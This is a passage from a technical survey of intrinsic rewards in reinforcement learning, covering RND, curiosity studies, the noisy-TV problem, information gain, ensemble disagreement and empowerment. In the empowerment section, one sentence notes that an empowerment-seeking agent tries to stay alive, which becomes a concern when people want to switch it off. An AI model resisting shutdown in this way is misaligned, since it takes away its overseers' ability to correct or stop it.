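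### Random Network Distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, measure novelty without a density model. Their method, RND, uses two neural networks that both take the current picture as input. The target network f gets random weights at the start and never changes. The predictor network f̂ trains on the pictures the agent meets and learns to copy the target's output. The agent's bonus is the copying error:

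r_int = ‖f̂(s_{t+1}) − f(s_{t+1})‖²

The predictor can copy the target's meaningless output well only for pictures similar to those it has trained on, so a large error marks an unfamiliar picture. Burda and colleagues showed this with images of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on many zeros and a varying number of images of another digit, then tested it on new images of that digit. Its error was smaller when it had trained on more examples of that digit.

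In principle, a predictor could learn to copy the target perfectly on every possible input, and the bonus would then vanish even in places the agent had never seen. The digit experiment suggests that ordinary training does not produce such a predictor. RND also needs careful scaling because the target can't adapt to dim or low-contrast pictures, so the researchers standardise every pixel before passing the image to either network.

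RND became known for beating the average human score on Montezuma's Revenge. Once its agents had collected all the points they could reliably get, they often kept interacting with dangerous objects, jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments stay rare in an agent's experience because they are hard to reach and survive, so the bonus for them remains high.

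The bonus is a rough measure of familiarity. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) reports that the bonus is uneven across states at the start of training, when all states are equally new, and becomes inconsistent again after many updates. The paper proposes training the predictor to match a random distribution of targets instead of a single target. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) takes a similar approach, drawing the target's output from a normal distribution.

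Researchers have also applied RND to language models. In *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026), a method that uses an RND bonus in a separate exploration stage raised a model's average score on five mathematics tests from 45.6 to 48.9. Ordinary training for four times as many steps gave 47.3. Adding a novelty bonus directly to the usual reward made the results worse.

### Fifty-four environments without a task reward

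Two months before the RND paper, much of the same team published *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), the broadest test of prediction error as an agent's only reward. They trained agents in 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two simulated robot tasks, two-player Pong and two mazes. The agents never received the game score, which the researchers used only for evaluation.

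They also hid the end of each game from the agents. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, a reward of 1 for every step survived is enough to produce a high score, so a signal that marks death would reveal part of the task. Without that signal, dying just moved the agent back to the start. The agents learned to avoid death anyway, because they had seen the start many times and could predict it.

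As in ICM, the bonus was the error in predicting features of the next picture. The study compared four ways of computing these features to find ones that are compact, stay stable during training, and capture everything important.

| Features | How they arise | Stable | Compact | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | The raw picture | Yes | No | Yes |
| Random | A fixed network with random weights | Yes | Maybe | Maybe |
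| Autoencoder | A network learns to compress and rebuild pictures | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inverse dynamics | A network learns to identify the agent's action, as in ICM | No | Yes | Maybe |

Agents that used raw pixels as features did badly in every environment. Autoencoder features did no better than random or inverse-dynamics features and were somewhat unstable. Agents with inverse-dynamics features scored higher than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, and agents with random features did so in 70%. The appendix gives slightly lower figures, 71% and 67%, for most of training. Inverse-dynamics features, which need to be trained, had a small advantage over untrained random features, beating them in 55% of the games.

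In Breakout, some curious agents scored comparably to agents trained on the score. Each broken brick left a more complicated pattern that was harder to predict, so the agent collected points as a by-product of looking for surprises. In Super Mario Bros., agents trained on 2,048 parallel copies of the game discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. Agents trained on 128 copies explored much less after the same number of updates, although each update also used a sixteenth as much experience.

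In two-player Pong, the researchers had one curiosity-driven agent control both paddles. Because the agent was playing itself, the score couldn't measure its skill, so they measured the length of the games. The rallies grew longer until they reached a limit of the Atari emulator, which began to cycle through background colours and stopped responding to the paddles. In ordinary Pong against the computer, the games also grew longer while the score levelled off, because the agent was keeping the ball in play and had no reason to win points.

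The results for the simulated robots were harder to measure. One robot learned to intercept and strike two balls. Another, with four legs and eight joints, developed something like walking. The researchers judged this from video because the task's score rewards movement in only one direction.

In a small transfer test, agents trained on Mario's first level and then on two others, with curiosity as their only reward throughout. Inverse-dynamics features helped on both new levels, while random features helped only on the one with the same colour scheme as the first.

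### Did curiosity learn the games, or did the games suit curiosity?

Burda and colleagues attribute these scores to the way games are designed, which would limit how far they generalise. Designers arrange games so that players keep meeting new things as they succeed. In Mario, unseen scenery lies towards the level's exit, and a player who dies goes back to scenery already seen. An agent that seeks novelty will therefore follow much the same path as one that seeks to win.

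The failures fit this account. The curious agents did worse than random play in Atlantis, Ice Hockey and some other games, and in some games they appeared to minimise the score. In ordinary Pong, the curious agent improved only at the part of the game that produced surprises. However, the researchers proposed the explanation after seeing the results and did not test it. A direct test would change one game so that its points no longer coincided with new scenery.

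Beating a random agent is also a low standard. Random play achieves little in most Atari games, yet agents using the better of the two feature types failed to beat it in about 12 of the 48 games. The study is good evidence that prediction error can produce complicated behaviour without a task reward, but much weaker evidence that the behaviour would be useful in places not designed for exploration, such as a warehouse, where the most surprising area may have nothing to do with the work.

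### The television in the maze

Burda and colleagues tested a thought experiment in one of their mazes, which had nine rooms. The agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching the room farthest from its start. An agent with only this reward never found that room, but with a curiosity bonus added, agents typically learned to reach it every time.

The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. This is the noisy-TV problem, in which an agent rewarded for surprise tends to fixate on a source of pure randomness. These agents still had a goal reward to draw them away from the screen, which an agent trained on curiosity alone would lack.

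The television works because prediction error mixes two kinds of uncertainty. Let m(s, a) be the average next state after action a in state s, which is the best prediction any model could make under squared error. The expected error is then

E‖s′ − f(s, a)‖² = E‖s′ − m(s, a)‖² + ‖m(s, a) − f(s, a)‖²

The first term on the right is aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness in the world, which learning cannot reduce. The second is epistemic uncertainty, the agent's ignorance, which shrinks as the model improves.

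Suppose an agent's reward is its model's squared prediction error, and pressing a button turns a screen black (0) or white (1) at random. The best prediction is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so each press gives a reward of 0.25 and a thousand presses give 250. A wall behind a closed door is always white. If the model starts with a guess of 0.5, the agent also gets 0.25 for its first look at the wall, but the model learns the colour from that look and later looks give nothing.

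Prediction error can persist even when outcomes are not random. Besides randomness and lack of data, Burda and colleagues list two causes of error in the RND paper. The model may be too small or lack information it needs, or its training may fail to find a good solution that exists. A machine that shuffles cards by a fixed but hidden rule could therefore trap a curious agent just as a television showing random images does.

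The team had seen no such trap in its large-scale tests on games. It found one in Montezuma's Revenge while comparing RND with an agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next picture. That agent kept moving back and forth between two rooms. The researchers had set the game to repeat the previous action at random, to stop agents from memorising fixed sequences of moves. Near the boundary between the rooms, the agent couldn't know whether its next step would take it across, and crossing changed the entire picture. Similar behaviour appeared in Private Eye and Pitfall!.

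### What the repairs change

ICM's filter removes noise unrelated to the agent, as the test with static showed. It fails if the agent holds the remote control. A sudden change of channel is then good evidence that the agent pressed the button, so training encourages the inverse model to keep information about the picture, which the forward model can't predict. *CIG* (2026) also reports that ICM resists pixel noise unrelated to the agent's actions, but that its bonus remains vulnerable to real randomness in their outcomes.

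RND's predictor learns to match a target that always gives the same output for the same picture, and it never has to predict which picture comes next. If a television shows three channels in random order, the predictor learns all three pictures and the bonus fades. The boundary between the two rooms in Montezuma's Revenge is harmless for the same reason. But static produces a new picture every time, so its bonus can stay high until the predictor has learned to match the target on static in general. With a bonus based on counts of exact pictures, the bonus for static never fades.

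In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) measured these weaknesses in a simple simulation of a car on a hill. They divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many cells each agent reached. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra action that froze the car and replaced the agent's observation with random numbers.

| Bonus | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise | Relative loss |
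|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error in inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |
| Novelty within an episode, by Kullback–Leibler divergence | 89.2% | 32.5% | 63.6% |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Novelty within an episode, by distance in time | 82.2% | 53.5% | 34.9% |
| Disagreement between several models | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
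| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |

Learning Progress Monitoring is Hou and colleagues' own method. It trains a second network to predict how large the world model's error would have been before its latest update, and rewards the agent for the difference between that prediction and the current error. On pure noise the two are about equal, so the reward is close to zero. The method lost the least coverage when noise was added, but four of its six rivals explored more without noise. Its lead over model disagreement in the noisy version is uncertain, because each figure averages five runs and its results varied widely between them.

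A random display can distract an agent that receives count-based novelty bonuses, even when the number of outcomes is limited. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, analyse a machine with an alarm that rings once or never. At the start, the agent can either inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves a display dark, or keep the display running. The display shows random digits and colours whose probabilities the agent already knows. Every observation carries one of four labels, and the bonus for seeing a label falls each time it appears.

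The researchers prove that for any run of at least 64 steps, the behaviour with the highest total bonus skips the inspection. In a simplified calculation with a bonus of 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has seen a label, an agent that sees one label a thousand times collects about 62 units of reward, while one that sees four labels 250 times each collects about 121. The second agent collects more because the bonus for each label shrinks more slowly when the label is seen less often. Over an unlimited run, both totals are infinite, so neither behaviour is preferred. Rewards for surprising observations favour the display however much weight the agent gives to the distant future. These proofs concern the best possible policy for each reward in a deliberately simple world, so they don't show how often a learning agent would get stuck in practice.

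### Subtracting what cannot be learned

If the aleatoric part of the error causes the trouble, an agent could estimate that part and subtract it. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) does this with a network that predicts both the next observation and how variable it will be. The method's success depends on how quickly the estimate becomes accurate. When Hou and colleagues tested it on images of digits that changed either predictably or at random, it took about 400 steps to stop rewarding the random changes, while their own method took about 150. The 2021 method also lost 60% of its coverage in the car experiment.

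Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, derive a related reward from a broader aim. They want to reward each update of the world model for reducing its error on everything the agent has seen so far, since an update that helps with the latest observation may spoil earlier ones. As with compression progress, checking the whole history after every step would be too slow. But if later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the improvements on each observation add up to a simple difference. When the error on one observation falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and then to 0.2, the improvements of 0.4 and 0.3 sum to 0.7, which is the first error minus the last. The agent therefore needs only its current error and an estimate of the error that will remain at the end of training:

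r_int = e(s_t, a_t) − c(s_t, a_t)

Here e is the world model's current error and c is the estimate, which comes from a second network, the critic. After each observation, the world model makes one update and the critic trains on the remaining error. If the current error is 0.5, the bonus is zero for a static-filled screen whose error will never fall below 0.5, and 0.5 for a learnable pattern.

The formula includes older methods as special cases. Setting c to zero gives the bonus used by Schmidhuber's first curious agents and by ICM, which amounts to assuming that the agent could eventually predict everything. Setting c to the error just after the latest update gives a one-step form of learning progress. Bhaskara and Wang expect the critic to do better than this single measurement because it averages over many similar observations, and because it is easier to learn how predictable something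 is than to predict it.

However, the critic learns while the world model is still being trained. A pattern that takes a long time to learn leaves a large error after each early update, so the critic could classify it as noise and steer the agent away. The estimate also depends on what this particular model can learn. This keeps the agent from wasting time on patterns beyond the model's capacity, but it also rules out some that a larger model could learn.

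Bhaskara and Wang tested the method in a small grid world that mixed learnable and random events. The agent's world model became accurate faster, and ended up more accurate, than with plain prediction error, visit counts or RND. They left out model disagreement, which requires several world models, and chose a simple grid so that only the reward would differ between agents. They have not yet shown that the critic can separate noise from ignorance when an agent sees its world through a camera.

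## Information gain

Information gain is the change an observation makes in an agent's beliefs about how the world works. An agent rewarded for information gain does not have to estimate noise separately. If it holds those beliefs as probabilities, it can also calculate before acting how much it should expect to learn from each action.

Information gain comes from statistics. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, introduced it for experiments that aim to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision. He expressed the experimenter's prior knowledge as a probability distribution over the unknown quantities, and used Claude Shannon's information theory to measure what the experiment adds.

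For a curious agent, the unknown quantities are the world's rules, such as the probability that a door opens when the agent pushes it. Let θ stand for these rules. If an agent with history h takes action a and observes o, its information gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of its new belief from its old one:

g = D( p(θ|h,a,o) ‖ p(θ|h) )

*Curiosity-Driven Exploration via Latent Bayesian Surprise* (2021) calls information gain "Bayesian surprise", following Itti and Baldi. It differs from surprisal, −log₂ p(o), which depends only on how improbable the observation o was.

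Before acting, the agent can average g over everything it might observe. The result is the mutual information between the next observation O and the rules:

I(O;θ) = H(O) − H(O|θ)

H(O|θ) is the aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain even if the agent knew the rules perfectly, so subtracting it leaves only what the agent can learn.

### A coin of unknown bias

Suppose an agent knows that a coin is fair. Each flip has a surprisal of 1 bit, but the result can't change the agent's belief about the coin, so the information gain is zero.

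Now suppose the agent considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. Its uncertainty about the first flip is again 1 bit. If it knew the bias, its uncertainty would be about 0.72 bits on average, because a biased coin is easier to predict. The first flip therefore yields about 0.28 bits of information about the bias. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the agent is almost sure that the coin is close to fair, and the next flip yields only about 0.007 bits.

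| Coin | Uncertainty about the next flip | Uncertainty if the bias were known | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be fair | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Unknown bias, first flip | 1 bit | 0.72 bits | 0.28 bits |
| Unknown bias, after 50 heads and 50 tails | 1 bit | 0.993 bits | 0.007 bits |

Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, prove a general limit on this gain. For an event with S possible outcomes, one more observation yields less than

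(S − 1)/(2n·ln 2) bits

on average. Here n is the number of observations so far plus a starting amount that reflects the agent's initial belief, which is 2 for the coin above. After 71 flips, the limit guarantees a gain below 0.01 bits. For a television that shows 1,000 pictures in random order, the same guarantee takes about 71,000 looks. In principle, then, the noisy-TV problem disappears, although a television with many pictures can hold the agent's attention for a long time.

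Belief change is resistant to noise, but it is not the better reward in every environment. *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) compared surprisal with a measure closer to Bayesian surprise in a wide range of environments. Both led to efficient exploration, especially surprisal.

### Rewarding changed estimates

*Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments* (Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1995) used information gain as a reward for a learning agent. The agent counts how often each action in each state has led to each next state and estimates the transition probabilities from these counts. After every step, it receives a reward based on how much the estimates have changed.

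If an action has led to a certain state three times out of four and does so again, the estimate rises from 0.75 to 0.8. If it has done so 300 times out of 400, one more such result raises the estimate by only about 0.0006. An action that always has the same result brings no reward after the first try, because its estimate stays at 1.

One test of this used a world with 100 states and 100 actions. In 99 of the states, every action but one left the agent where it was, and the remaining action moved it to the next state. In the last state, every action sent the agent to a random state, so almost everything worth learning was there. The curious agent learned to reach that state quickly. Its estimates captured 99.7% of the world's total entropy after about 26 million steps, while a randomly acting agent needed 1.6 billion.

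In a smaller version with 10 states, the curious agent's model was much less accurate than the random agent's after 1,024 steps and overtook it only after more than 8,000, because the curious agent first had to discover where it could learn. Storck and colleagues also noted that random exploration was a weak baseline.

### Planning for later gains

An action that teaches nothing now may lead to a place where the agent can learn a lot. Sun and colleagues account for this with a curiosity Q-value, the total information the agent can expect to gain over its next τ steps if it starts with action a:

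q_τ(h,a) = I(O;θ) + E[ max q_{τ−1}(h′,a′) ]

The first term is the expected gain from the action itself. The second is the most the agent can expect to gain from its remaining steps, averaged over the longer histories h′ that the action might produce. An agent that always picks the action with the highest value maximizes its expected total information gain over a fixed lifetime.

This calculation works because information gains add up on average, but they may not in a particular case. Suppose the coin of unknown bias lands heads and then tails. The flips change the agent's belief by 0.28 and 0.38 bits, yet its final belief is only 0.18 bits from the original, because the tail partly reversed the effect of the head. Adding up past gains can therefore overstate how much the agent has learned.

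Exact planning takes too much computation for all but the smallest problems, because the number of possible futures multiplies with every step. With 4 possible actions and 10 possible observations, looking ahead 10 steps means examining 40¹⁰ sequences, or about 10 million billion. Sun and colleagues propose a shortcut in which the agent plans as if its beliefs would stay fixed, takes one step, updates its beliefs and plans again. With this shortcut, computing time grows much more slowly with the size of the problem. The shortcut also becomes more accurate with experience, if the agent can get from any state to any other.

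One experiment tested a planning agent against others in a world of 60 states, with a cluster of five states at each end of a 50-state corridor. Moves in the corridor had predictable results, while moves inside the clusters had random ones whose probabilities the agent had to learn. An agent that used past information gains as its reward got stuck in the first cluster, because the corridor stopped yielding information after a few attempts. The planning agent travelled back and forth between the clusters and learned fastest, particularly at the start. The published comparison shows only one typical run of 4,000 steps, so it illustrates why planning helps but is weaker evidence of how much.

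### VIME: beliefs about a network's weights

Keeping a count for every transition is impossible in most worlds. *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a simulated walking robot whose states and actions together take 26 numbers to describe. Even with ten possible values for each number, a table of counts would need 10²⁶ entries.

VIME replaces the table with a Bayesian neural network, which stores each weight as a bell curve instead of a single number. The curve's centre is the best guess for the weight, and its width shows how uncertain that guess is. The network predicts the next state from the current state and action. Once the agent has seen the real next state, VIME calculates how that observation would change the curves. The agent's bonus is the divergence between the new and old curves.

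If only the centre of a curve moves, from μ to μ′, and its standard deviation σ stays the same, that weight contributes

(μ′ − μ)²/(2σ²·ln 2) bits

A shift of 0.1 adds about 0.03 bits when σ is 0.5 and about 2.9 bits when σ is 0.05, so changing a confident belief adds far more to the bonus. VIME then divides each bonus by the typical size of recent ones. A typical bonus therefore stays about the same size even when the agent has little left to learn, instead of fading as it did with the coin.

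Houthooft and colleagues tested VIME on three simulated control tasks that gave no reward until the agent succeeded. In one, a cheetah-like robot earned a reward only after moving forward five units. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their movements almost never reached the goal in any task, and a prediction-error bonus also did badly. With VIME, agents succeeded in most cases. In all three tasks, the state consisted of at most 20 numbers, which is far simpler than a camera image.

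A much simpler method can be competitive with VIME. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024) discusses a count-based bonus that groups similar states and counts visits to each group. This method did worse than VIME with the cheetah, about equally well in a task where a car must escape from a valley, and better in a harder task where a swimming robot must learn to move before it can collect anything.

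VIME also connects information gain to compression progress. If the network's approximate beliefs were exact, the improvement in compression would equal the divergence that measures information gain, but with the old and new beliefs swapped. Houthooft and colleagues tried both versions and found no significant difference. The two drives are still distinct because, as Herrmann and Schmidhuber point out, information gain does not usually count the length of the model's own description.

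### Disagreement within an ensemble

An agent can also represent uncertainty by training several ordinary networks and comparing their predictions. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, use five world models with different starting weights and train each on a different random sample of the agent's experience. Every model takes in features of the current state and an action, and predicts features of the next state. The reward is the variance of their predictions:

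r_int = (1/K)·Σ ‖f_k(s,a) − f̄(s,a)‖²

Here K is the number of models, f_k is the prediction of model k, and f̄ is the average prediction.

In the earlier example, a screen turns black (0) or white (1) at random when the agent presses a button. Early in training, the five models might predict 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, which gives a reward of 0.08. With enough data, all five settle near 0.5 and the reward falls almost to zero, although each model's squared error stays near 0.25.

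One test of this used images of handwritten digits. A 0 always led to another 0, while a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. A prediction-error bonus stayed higher for images of 1, but disagreement fell almost to zero for both. In a maze containing a television with random channels, an agent with the disagreement bonus did better than one with a prediction-error bonus. Without the television, the two did about equally well.

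The bonus for noise fades only as the models converge, and exploration by disagreement still lost some coverage in Hou and colleagues' noisy car simulation. Training several models can also take a lot of computation. *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists 26.47 million parameters for an ensemble and 2.65 million for the single world model used by prediction-error methods.

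An agent can compute disagreement without seeing the next state. It can therefore use its models to calculate directly how a small change in the action would change the reward, and adjust its policy without trial and error. Pathak and colleagues used this method to train a real robot arm that could push or grasp objects on a table. After 700 interactions, about 67% of its actions touched objects it had never seen before, compared with 17% for random actions.

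A robot trained by trial and error, with prediction error as its reward, touched the objects only 1% of the time. It differed from the robot trained on disagreement in both reward and training method, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from disagreement. The experiment also measured only contact with objects, which is a useful start but much less than skill at handling them.

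### Plan2Explore

When a bonus depends on what the agent has just observed, the agent learns that a place was worth visiting only after going there, and by then the place may have little left to teach. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, address this with Plan2Explore, which looks for future disagreement inside a learned world model. The method repeats four steps:

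1. It trains the world model on all camera images and actions collected so far. The model turns each image into a compact internal state and learns to predict how that state will change.
2. It trains five small networks to predict the features of the next image from the current internal state and an action.
3. It trains an exploration policy on imagined sequences of states, with the variance of the five predictions as the reward.
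4. It runs this policy in the real environment and adds the new images to its data.

Plan2Explore produces a world model and a collection of experience that are not tied to any task. When someone later supplies a reward function, the agent can train a new policy inside that model. On a range of simulated control tasks, Plan2Explore performed almost as well as an agent that had received task rewards throughout training.

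Sekar and colleagues also explain why disagreement approximates information gain. Their five networks assume the same fixed amount of noise everywhere, which makes H(O|θ) a constant. Maximising information gain then means maximising H(O), which grows as the five predictions differ more. But the networks learn only average outcomes, so if a thermometer reads 20 degrees on average, an agent gets no reward for finding out whether its readings vary by one degree or by ten.

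### Active inference

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues combine information gain with goals in active inference, a theory of perception and action. *Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control* (2021) draws on their work from 2015, which calls the value of information "epistemic value". In a simple form, the agent prefers actions with a high value of

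E[log₂ P(o)] + expected information gain

Here P(o) describes the agent's preferences as probabilities, with higher values for observations it prefers. Researchers usually reverse the signs and have the agent minimise the result, which is called expected free energy.

For example, suppose P is 1/2 for a warm room and 1/8 for a cold one. The agent learns nothing by entering the warm room, so that room's value is −1. The cold room's value is −3 plus the number of bits the agent expects to learn there, so the agent enters it only if it expects to learn more than 2 bits. Once it has learned all it can there, it chooses the warm room. The agent can gain information about its present situation, such as which room contains food, as well as about the general rules of the world.

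### The choice of model

The rewards in all these methods depend on what the agent's model can represent. Sun and colleagues note that a model need not match the real world, but that the choice of model affects what the agent can learn. Suppose a coin-flipping machine alternates between heads and tails. If the model has only a single number for the coin's bias, its estimate will settle on a fair coin, and after 100 flips the expected information gain from the next one will be only 0.007 bits. A model that took the previous flip as input could have predicted every result.

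A model that is too flexible causes the opposite problem. A black-and-white screen of 64 by 64 pixels can show 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ pictures. If the model gives each picture its own unknown probability and starts with the same kind of open belief as for the coin, every frame of static will keep yielding about 0.6 bits of information for longer than any agent could watch. If the model tracked only the share of white pixels, static would yield little information after a few frames. The guarantee against the noisy-TV problem therefore holds only if the model can learn the noise's probabilities in a reasonable time.

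### Useful and useless facts

Information gain, like compression progress, measures bits regardless of how useful they are. A robot might gain 1 bit by finding out which of two doors leads to its charger, and 10 bits by finding out which of 1,024 equally likely patterns is on the wallpaper. If the robot were rewarded only for information, it would study the wallpaper first.

An agent that pursues a task reward would value the same facts differently. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the ideal policy for such an agent, which also considers how much each action reveals about the world, but only because the agent can later use the information to earn more reward. The agent would gain nothing from learning the wallpaper's pattern unless the pattern affected the task. Finding this policy exactly takes so much computation that most algorithms only approximate it. It also requires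 a task reward, which an agent in reward-free pre-training does not have.

In additional experiments reported in 1995, Storck and colleagues found that curiosity sped up learning to earn task reward in one environment and slowed it down in another.

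## Empowerment and skill discovery

Empowerment rewards an agent for what it can do. An agent that studies wallpaper learns something, but it can't do anything new as a result. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced the measure in 2005, defining it as the maximum information, in bits, that an agent's choice of actions from a given state can carry into its future observations.

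*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) illustrates the idea with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even if they have no bottle to open and haven't worked out when they might need it. The paper treats this as a preference for being prepared and uses empowerment to quantify it.

For an agent in state s that looks n steps ahead, the definition is

Emp(s) = max I(A₁…Aₙ; S′ | s)

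Here A₁…Aₙ is the sequence of actions, S′ is what the agent observes at the end, and the maximum is over all ways of assigning probabilities to the sequences. Engineers call this maximum the capacity of a channel, the most information that a noisy line can carry reliably. The actions are the message sent, and the final observation is the message received. The probabilities are used only to calculate a state's empowerment, so the agent doesn't have to act on them. An agent that pursues empowerment compares the states it could move to and heads for those with higher empowerment.

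### Counting the cells within reach

When each action sequence has exactly one result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about. Suppose an agent on a grid can move in four directions or stay where it is, and looks two steps ahead. In the open it can reach 13 cells: its own, four one step away and eight two steps away.

| Situation | Reachable cells | Empowerment |
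|---|---|---|
| In the open | 13 | 3.7 bits |
| Beside a straight wall | 9 | 3.2 bits |
| In a corner | 6 | 2.6 bits |
| Dead | 1 | 0 bits |

A dead agent has zero empowerment because all its actions lead to the same observation. An agent that pursues empowerment will try to stay alive even without a separate reward for survival, which becomes a concern when people want to switch it off.

The agent's 25 two-step sequences reach only 13 cells, because several sequences end in the same place. If it chose all 25 equally often, it would end up on its starting cell one time in five, and its final position would carry only 3.5 bits. The maximum of 3.7 bits requires choosing sequences with probabilities that make all 13 cells equally likely.

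Klyubin and his colleagues first tested empowerment in a maze of 10 by 10 cells, with a horizon of five steps. The values ranged from 3.46 bits, or 11 reachable cells, to 5.52 bits, or 46 cells. Cells with high empowerment tended to have a short average distance to the rest of the maze, even though the calculation covered only five steps. Salge and colleagues warn that this may not hold in other environments, since an agent can't account for anything beyond its horizon.

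### Unreliable actions

Noise lowers empowerment because it makes the agent's choices harder to infer from their results. Suppose one button turns a screen black and another turns it white. If both always work, the agent has 1 bit of empowerment. If each button has the other's effect 10% of the time, seeing the screen leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about which button the agent pressed, so empowerment falls to 0.53 bits. If each button has the other's effect half the time, empowerment is zero.

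The kind of failure matters as well as its frequency. If a button that misfires leaves the screen visibly blank, nobody can mistake the failure for a success, and the channel carries 0.9 bits at the same 10% failure rate.

Empowerment avoids the noisy-TV problem. If an agent's only button switches a television to a random channel, the agent can only press it or not, so its empowerment is at most 1 bit, even if the television has a thousand channels. A remote control with ten working channel buttons would give the agent about 3.3 bits.

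Empowerment gives an agent little reason to explore. Salge and his co-authors point out that an agent may know very little about its surroundings and still be satisfied, as long as its empowerment is high where it is. They see the measure as a complement to curiosity. They also note that an agent maximising empowerment won't seek out a goal that offers few options. For example, a robot can do less in its charging dock than in the middle of the room.

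### What the agent can sense

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes, so it depends on the agent's sensors as well as its actions. Klyubin and his colleagues showed this using a grid with a box in the middle, varying whether the agent could push the box and whether it could see the box.

When the agent could both push and see the box, its empowerment was highest near the box, because two routes to the same cell could leave the box in different places and so lead to different outcomes. When the agent could push the box but not see it, its empowerment was the same everywhere, although its actions had the same effects on the world. A box fixed in place lowered the agent's empowerment in nearby cells by blocking its way, whether or not the agent could see it.

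A designer can steer an agent by choosing which sensors are used to compute its empowerment. Salge and colleagues suggest using only a location sensor if the agent should concentrate on moving around. The agent then has no task reward, but the designer has still decided which changes count toward its empowerment.

Too much control can also make the measure useless. With a horizon of 100 steps, an agent in the small maze might reach all 100 cells from anywhere, which would give every cell the same 6.6 bits. An agent that remembered all its past actions would have a similar problem, since each action sequence would lead to a different observation from any starting point. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because gods who know and control everything find no situation better than another.

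### Computing empowerment

In a world with noise, the agent can't just count outcomes. It must find the probabilities that make its action sequences as easy to tell apart as possible. The standard method for small worlds is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm:

1. Give every action sequence a the same probability p(a).
2. For each sequence, compute d(a), the Kullback–Leibler divergence of its outcomes from the average outcomes of all sequences.
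3. Multiply each p(a) by 2^d(a), then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the average of d(a), which is the estimate of empowerment, stops changing.

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) analyses a case that shows why the probabilities matter. It amounts to a lamp that is off and two buttons. One button does nothing, and the other turns the lamp on half the time. With equal probabilities, d(a) is 0.42 bits for the useless button and 0.21 for the other, so the first estimate is 0.31 bits. The algorithm then lowers the probability of the unreliable button from 0.5 to 0.46, and eventually to 0.4, where it settles with an estimate of 0.32 bits.

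The number of sequences grows too fast for this method to handle much longer ones. An agent with five moves has about 9.8 million sequences of ten steps and 95 trillion of twenty. The algorithm needs the probable outcomes of each one and must be rerun for every state the agent might move to. *Efficient Empowerment*, a 2015 paper, describes this as too much computation for a robot to do while operating and proposes a faster approximation.

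*Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015), by Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Jimenez Rezende, takes a different approach. It trains a neural network, the decoder, to guess which actions the agent took from its first and last states. As *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains, the method then maximises a lower bound on the mutual information instead of the mutual information itself. In its basic form the bound is

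I(A;S′) ≥ H(A) + E[log₂ q(A|s,S′)]

Here A is the whole action sequence and q is the probability that the decoder gives to the correct one. If the agent chooses among eight equally likely sequences, H(A) is 3 bits. If the decoder always gives the correct sequence a probability of 1/2, the bound is 3 − 1 = 2 bits, and raising that probability to 1 would raise the bound to 3 bits. The method alternates between improving the decoder and shifting probability towards sequences that it can identify.

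This removes the need to list every sequence, but the decoder still has to identify a long sequence of actions from its result, and many sequences have the same result. The best probabilities also depend on a sum over all sequences, which another network must approximate. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that these approximations led to unstable updates, which spoiled the data the agent collected next. *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation* (2019) points to the more general obstacle that, without assumptions about the data, a reliable lower bound on mutual information requires exponentially many samples.

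Both methods also fix the whole action sequence before the agent acts. A walking robot that had to choose its next hundred motor commands without feedback would probably fall over. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) shows that an agent that can respond to its observations has at least as much empowerment as one that can't, because it can still ignore them and follow a fixed sequence.

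### Skills that a classifier can recognise

Skill discovery replaces fixed action sequences with behaviours that react to what happens. The agent's policy π(a|s,z) takes an extra input, the skill code z, which stays constant while the skill runs. The codes have no preset meanings, so training has to give each one a behaviour that an observer could identify from its outcome.

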